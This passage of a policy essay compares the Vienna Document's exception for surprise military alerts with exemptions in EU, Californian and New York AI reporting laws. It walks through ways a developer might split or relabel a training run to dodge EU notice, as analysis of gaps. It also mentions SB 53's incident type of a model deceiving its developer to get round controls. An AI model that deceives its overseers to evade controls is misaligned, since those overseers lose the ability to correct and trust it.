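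The missing data make any notice of an alert less useful, because foreign staffs can no longer check the units it names against a current Russian list of brigades and home bases. Governments with good intelligence services can compile their own list, but smaller states depend more on the exchange.

Zagorski (2024) describes the Vienna Document as "not operational" during the war. This is largely true of relations between Russia and the West but overstates the case for the OSCE as a whole. The European Leadership Network counts 52 states that supplied their data on time in 2023. It also reports slow progress in continuing talks on more visits and a larger pool of inspectors.

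Belarus, Russia's closest ally, meanwhile used the document to announce its snap check of February 2025. BelTA reported that the check tested whether mechanised units could prepare their weapons and move to assigned areas. It included reservists and trials of drones working with ground troops. Belarus's neighbours had reason to want the notice, since Russian troops had invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory three years earlier.

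BelTA did not publish the number of troops. Belarus called the notice voluntary, which implies that the check was below the thresholds for required notice. The notice shows that a government can inform others around the start of a surprise test without spoiling it. But it does little to resolve the American objection to voluntary measures, because Belarus could choose not to give notice next time.

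The states can still reach some agreements under the consensus rule. According to the OSCE (2026), they agreed on the organisation's 2027 budget on 27 November 2026. But that budget only keeps the organisation running, whereas a stricter rule on alerts would bind the Russian army. At the end of 2026 the exception was apparently unchanged from the 2011 document.

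## What the case suggests about exemptions in AI reporting rules

Several exemptions in artificial intelligence (AI) reporting laws resemble the no-notice exception. The closest in wording are two European clauses that let the authorities use an AI system and ask for permission afterwards, but these have safeguards that the Vienna Document lacks. The exclusions for research, internal use and national security have weaker safeguards, because the party that would otherwise have to report decides whether it is exempt and often leaves no record of the decision.

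The Russian inspections suggest four questions about any exemption: who decides that it applies, whether anyone else can check, whether a late report still arrives in time to act on, and whether anyone limits or counts its use. Under the no-notice exception, the state holding the alert decides that it qualifies, others can hardly check, notice comes as the troops set off, and no one limits or counts alerts.

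None of the AI laws refers to the Vienna Document. The parallels are interpretations of the legal texts, not findings by a regulator or a court.

### Acting first and asking afterwards

The European Union's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, but a member state may allow their use for three purposes: finding missing people and the victims of certain crimes, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and locating suspects in serious crimes. Each use needs permission beforehand from a court or an independent authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, gives the current text.

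In urgent cases, Article 5(3) lets police start without permission if they request it "without undue delay, at the latest within 24 hours". If the court refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

Police therefore decide at first whether a case is urgent, as a general staff decides whether to warn its troops. But a court then reviews the request, and the police have to justify its lateness, whereas Russia never had to tell anyone why its troops needed to be surprised. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*, which reproduces the official explanation of the clause, getting permission first must have been "effectively and objectively impossible".

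The request can still come too late for the people affected. Police could scan the crowd at a four-hour demonstration and finish long before the request was due, much as a three-day alert can end before observers have a right to attend. The Act also sets no deadline for the court's answer. A refusal the next day would require the police to delete the data but would not undo an arrest. Deletion still takes away part of what the police gained by acting without permission, and the Vienna Document has no comparable remedy.

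Under the Act, police must notify two national regulators of each use, and the regulators send yearly reports to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which publishes combined figures. The reports must include the number of decisions on requests for permission and their results. The Act does not limit how often police may rely on urgency, and it does not require separate figures for urgent cases. If police made 200 requests in a year, 150 of them after the search had begun, the published figures could show only the total of 200. The Commission could prevent this by asking for separate figures in the template it writes for the reports.

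There is little experience with these rules so far. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that a year later no authority had announced any enforcement action under Article 5. A 2026 report by the European Commission noted that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states were still choosing their authorities.

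Article 46 concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in policing, hiring and emergency services. Providers must normally show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. *Article 46*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows a regulator to waive this step for a limited period, for exceptional reasons such as public security or saving lives. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without the waiver if they request it "during or after the use without undue delay", according to the European Commission's *Recital 130*.

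This clause is looser than the one on facial recognition because it sets no deadline in hours and lets users request permission after they have finished using the system. A rescue service could spend three days using an unchecked system to decide which flood victims to reach first, and request permission only after the flood. Securiti, a data security company, explains that after a refusal the user must stop and discard the results, but this would have little effect once the rescue was over.

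There is still a good case for the clause, because a rescue service may have to respond to a flood before it can finish the paperwork, and a regulator separate from the service judges the request. Regulators must also tell the Commission and the other member states about the waivers they grant, so there is a partial count. The clause has had little effect so far, because the high-risk requirements have been delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

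### Notice of large models

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to the 42-day rule concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must assess the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps.

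The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers reserve computing power before the main training run and should estimate the total at that point. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start then. For a three-month run, the notice would arrive at least eleven weeks before the end.

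There is no exception for a training run that begins suddenly, and a developer could hardly claim to need one. The weakness is that the developer makes the estimate. The Commission receives the figure and a description of the method only if the estimate is above the threshold, although a developer whose estimate is below it should keep checking its total as training continues. A regulator that suspects an undercount is then in a similar position to a government that suspects an exercise has more than 9,000 troops.

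The Commission has better remedies than that government. It can classify a model itself if it learns that the developer failed to notify, and it can fine the developer. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Russia's decision that its exercises needed no observers, by contrast, took effect at once, and nobody could overrule it.

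If the Commission accepts a developer's argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again. The Commission also publishes a list of the models it treats as having systemic risk. The guidelines explaining these rules are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### A training run in pieces

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 20% above the threshold, and doesn't want to tell the Commission. It could divide or relabel the work in several ways.

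Training the model in two halves of 6 × 10^24 FLOP and calling them version 1 and version 2 should not let the developer avoid giving notice. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main training run as work on the same model, so the halves add up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the developer planned both from the start, the notice is due within two weeks of its first estimate. The Commission's rule works like the joint counting that would have made it harder for Russia to divide a force among several commands.

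If the halves were instead two unrelated models, each trained from scratch, the developer would not have to give notice. This is reasonable because the threshold is meant to identify powerful models, not companies that do a lot of training overall.

The developer could also call the first third of the work an experiment. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with the "large pre-training run" that builds its general abilities, though smaller experimental runs may come first. Suppose the "experiment" takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and the main run takes 8 × 10^24. If the main run continues from the experiment's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), the label is false, because the experiment built part of the model. But the evidence is in the developer's own logs. A dispute over the label would resemble the one over Russia's 38,000 troops in February 2014, which depended on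 orders that only the General Staff had seen, except that the Commission can demand documents from a developer.

Another method is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The developer could train a large model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it in-house and sell a small one that took only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distil. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger one behind it did. By the same reasoning, the large model's compute should count towards the systemic-risk threshold.

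An evader's most promising route is to bring in a second company. The first company trains the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, and the second adds 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of almost 1.2 × 10^25. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a company that modifies another company's model becomes its provider, the party with the legal duties, only if it uses more than a third of the original computing work. A third is 3 × 10^24 here, so the second company stays just below that limit.

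The result then depends on whether the partner is working for the first company, because the guidelines count work done on a provider's behalf as the provider's own. This is very similar to the Vienna Document's test of whether troops serve under a single operational command. A contract or emails might show whether the partner is working for the first company. If the partner is independent, the Commission could still point out that the Act refers to the total computation used in training, but it would have to establish which company should have notified it.

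### Research, internal use and national security

The simplest way for a developer to avoid having to give notice may be to keep a model in-house and classify it as research. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models made solely for scientific research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market.

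These exclusions can conflict with the Commission's wish for notice before training ends, because every model is still in development then. The rules are consistent if the developer plans to sell the model, but a developer that has not decided, or that denies any such plan, can argue that it owes no notice yet. Its intentions are about as hard for outsiders to check as whether a brigade expected an alert. If it then released the model eight months after training, the Commission might get its first notice when the model was already in daily use.

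The European Commission has tried to limit the gap for internal use. According to its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model that a developer builds into its own system normally counts as being on the market. There is an exception for purely internal processes that do not affect other people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, but models with systemic risk cannot use it. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes essential to a service for others. A company that runs its European chatbot service with the help of an unreleased model would probably have to notify the Commission of that model.

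The EU AI Act covers putting a system into service "in the Union", so it may not cover a model used only by researchers in California to design the next model. Similarly, the Vienna Document does not cover military activities in Russia east of the Urals. In both cases, an activity outside the covered area can matter a great deal to people inside it.

The exclusion for national security goes further. The Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", even when a private company supplies or operates them. This removes the duty to report, which the no-notice exception only delays. The main limit is the word "exclusively", which would rule out a system that an intelligence service shares with ordinary police. But the Act does not specify who decides whether a system qualifies, and the EU's regulators receive no reports that would let them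 count the excluded systems. National parliaments and courts may still supervise these systems. The EU probably could not have regulated much more, because member states have kept responsibility for their own security.

Article 6 handles a self-declared exemption better. A company may decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, perhaps because the software only sorts job applications by date. It must then write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and show regulators its reasons on request. It cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

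The company still decides first whether it is exempt, but regulators can count how often companies claim exemption and question any of the claims. The Vienna Document's notification form, by contrast, has no entry where a state must claim that its troops had no warning. The EU could extend the Article 6 approach to large research models. A developer that had trained a model above the threshold and considered it exempt would send the Commission a short confidential notice saying so. The notice would cost little compared with the training, and a false notice would be easier to punish than a failure to report.

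### California and New York

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, directly addresses internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), these larger developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies.

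The developer therefore has some control over when the state learns of a danger. If it chose yearly summaries, it could train a model, use it for months and retire it between reports. The word "reasonable" gives the office grounds to object to the schedule, but requiring the office's approval would be better.

The summaries are confidential and, according to the bill's digest on CalMatters, exempt from public records requests. Confidentiality protects trade secrets without delaying the report, and makes early notice easier to ask for. A private warning to a few neighbouring governments before a military alert would work the same way. But outside experts cannot check what the developer has told the state. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lies takes a legal risk.

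Under a separate rule in SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. In all three the harm has already happened, so the report comes too late to prevent the incident, though it can help the state prevent another.

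The statute adds a fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe. It exempts deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it, for much the same reason as the military exception. Developers need to test how their models behave under pressure, and they might test less if they had to report every successful test as an incident. But the developer designs the evaluation and describes it afterwards, so it could pass off an unexpected deception as a planned one. Writing and dating a test plan before the evaluation would largely prevent this without spoiling the test.

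New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. The clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so in both states a developer that investigates slowly can report late and still meet the deadline. The Vienna Document has a similar weakness, since a state can argue that an alert begins only when the troops leave their barracks.

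| Exemption or duty | Who decides first | Who can check | When the authorities learn | Limit or count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-notice exception | The state holding the alert | Other governments, with few inspections | As the troops set off | None |
| Urgent facial recognition | Police | A court or independent authority | Request due within 24 hours | Yearly figures, no limit |
| Urgent use of a high-risk system | Police or rescue services | A regulator | During or after use | Regulators report waivers, no limit |
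| EU notice of large models | The developer estimates | The Commission | Within two weeks of knowing | Published list of models |
| EU research exclusion | The developer | Nobody routinely | No report required | None |
| EU national security exclusion | Not specified | No EU regulator | No report required | None |
| EU self-declared low risk | The company | Regulators, on request | Before sale | EU database |
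| California internal-use summaries | The developer sets the schedule | The state, in part | Every three months, or as scheduled | Confidential reports |

### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that AI regulators have legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to inspect companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models. Its officials may enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal offices under the European Union's amending law. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover. The Vienna Document provides for only a few short inspections a year and no fines.

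Because a false claim can prove expensive, these powers reduce the danger of a self-declared exemption, but they do not remove it. The inspectors may enter only premises in the Union, while many large developers train their models elsewhere. The AI Office also has to suspect something before it knows where to look, and an exemption that leaves no record gives it little evidence for suspicion.

AI developers also lack the best argument for the no-notice exception, which is that advance warning spoils the test. The people who train a large model plan it for months, and telling a regulator does not change the result. Developers have good reasons to keep their plans from competitors, but they can do so by giving notice confidentially. The emergency clauses are different because police or rescuers may have no time to give notice, but they can still explain their actions the next day.

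AI laws are also easier to amend than OSCE rules. In the OSCE, one state's objection can block a stricter rule on alerts for years. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 without needing every member state to agree, and the Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects. But easy amendment can also weaken a law, as when the same amendments postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The OSCE's consensus rule let Russia preserve a bad exception, but it would also have stopped anyone from widening that exception.

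Frequent use of an exemption matters less in AI reporting than it did with Russia's snap exercises. Each harmless exercise made the next one a weaker warning, because neighbours could judge it by little except the troop movements. A regulator with enough staff can read each developer's file and ask for more information, which a foreign general staff cannot do.

The Russian inspections suggest that a party can use an exemption against its purpose without clearly breaking the rule, if the exemption depends on facts that only that party knows. But they are a single, unusual case, in which a nuclear power used one of its alerts while seizing a neighbour's territory. Companies can be secretive too, but they answer to courts, investors and employees who may talk to regulators. The case therefore does not show that AI developers will abuse their exemptions. Nor does it show that heavy use is a sign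 of abuse, since most of Russia's inspections seem to have been real tests.

The case does not show that better reporting would prevent harm. American intelligence had a warning about Crimea but could do little with it. A regulator that learned of a dangerous model in time would likewise need the power and the will to stop its use.

### Confidence-building measures for AI

Some researchers have already proposed borrowing from military confidence-building. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested, among other measures, an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement that set rules for encounters between the two countries' ships at sea. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, reports on a workshop that OpenAI held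 with a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Participants proposed measures for the large models that companies build, including crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published model descriptions and joint testing.

Governments have begun to make such promises. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web. The call sets no deadlines. Later that month the British prime minister's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would include independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents.

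Such promises are closer to the Vienna Document than the EU's law is, because no regulator enforces them with inspections and fines. Their exemptions therefore need more care. If each signatory of the Paris Call decides for itself when outside testing is appropriate, a signatory that never allows it can still claim to comply. The Manchester Compact could avoid this by requiring governments and companies to tell the others, in confidence if necessary, each time they rely on an exemption and why.
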